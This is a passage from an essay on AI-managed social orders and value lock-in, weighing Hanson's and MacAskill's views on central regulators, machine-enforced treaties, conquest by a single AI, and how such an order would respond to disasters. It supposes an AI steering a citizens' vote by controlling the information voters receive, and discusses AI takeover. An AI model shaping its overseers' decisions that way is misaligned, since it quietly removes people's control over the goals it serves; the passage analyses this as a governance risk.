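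Hanson objects that a body strong enough to limit competition between nations, or to keep the world safe for centuries of reflection, could also impose its own values permanently. He guesses that values would converge much faster under central regulators than through competition alone. He also doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values in the past, so the benefit might not justify the risk.

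Experience with constitutions partly supports Hanson. Unamendable clauses can protect a democracy or its opponents, depending on who writes them. Garlicki and Roznai note that a populist movement strong enough to adopt a new constitution could add its own unamendable clauses, which would make the old order harder to restore.

Hanson's objection is weaker against arrangements that do not need a central power. MacAskill describes treaties that two countries could enforce by building all their military and police machines to obey the terms, provided each could inspect the other's machines. Neither country would rule the other, although together they could still dominate everyone else. Hanson must also assume that unregulated competition would not end in conquest, since a conqueror would have the same dangerous power as a regulator. He doubts that one AI could suddenly take over the world, while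 MacAskill thinks conquest may be the most likely way for a single set of values to become dominant. Their disagreement therefore depends largely on how likely conquest would be if nobody had the power to prevent it.

### When the AI decides what a shock requires

Shocks changed past institutions partly because people with different aims could take advantage of the disruption, as English serfs did after the Black Death. In an AI-managed order, machines that already had a goal would respond to a famine by comparing rationing, new greenhouses and relocation, then choosing whatever brought welfare back within its limits at the lowest cost. A different famine might lead to a different policy, but the choice would not depend on who was angry or well organised, except insofar as their anger affected welfare.

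Under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, the order's future policies are not locked in, but only because they depend on weather that the imagined observer cannot predict. Citizens still have no say over them. Ord's question about what people can change is vague, but it covers this loss of control, which a measure of uncertainty alone would miss.

Shocks would also matter less in the long run. Suppose a disaster lowers welfare by 40 points and the order halves the remaining shortfall every year. After ten years, the shortfall would be only about 0.04 points. The founders' choice of target would still matter a million years later, but most disasters would have almost no lasting effect on the quantity the order protected. They could still change other things permanently. For example, a city that moved inland might stay there.

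Founders who wanted shocks to be able to change the goal could require a vote on it after any severe crisis. For example, if a tenth of the population fell below the welfare limits for a full year, citizens would decide whether those limits still made sense. But the AI would measure welfare, forecast the results of each option and perhaps write the information voters received. It could influence the outcome without breaking a rule, even if it was only trying to be helpful.

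Schön thought the best opportunities for learning were at the edges of a system, and that the centre should help society learn instead of training it. An order could apply this by letting any district call the vote, using its own records and advisers. Stewart Ranson, an education scholar, criticised Schön for leaving out democratic politics, arguing that societies learn about themselves through public debate. Meeting that criticism would also require letting citizens argue about the target between crises, and call a vote even when the AI had detected no emergency.
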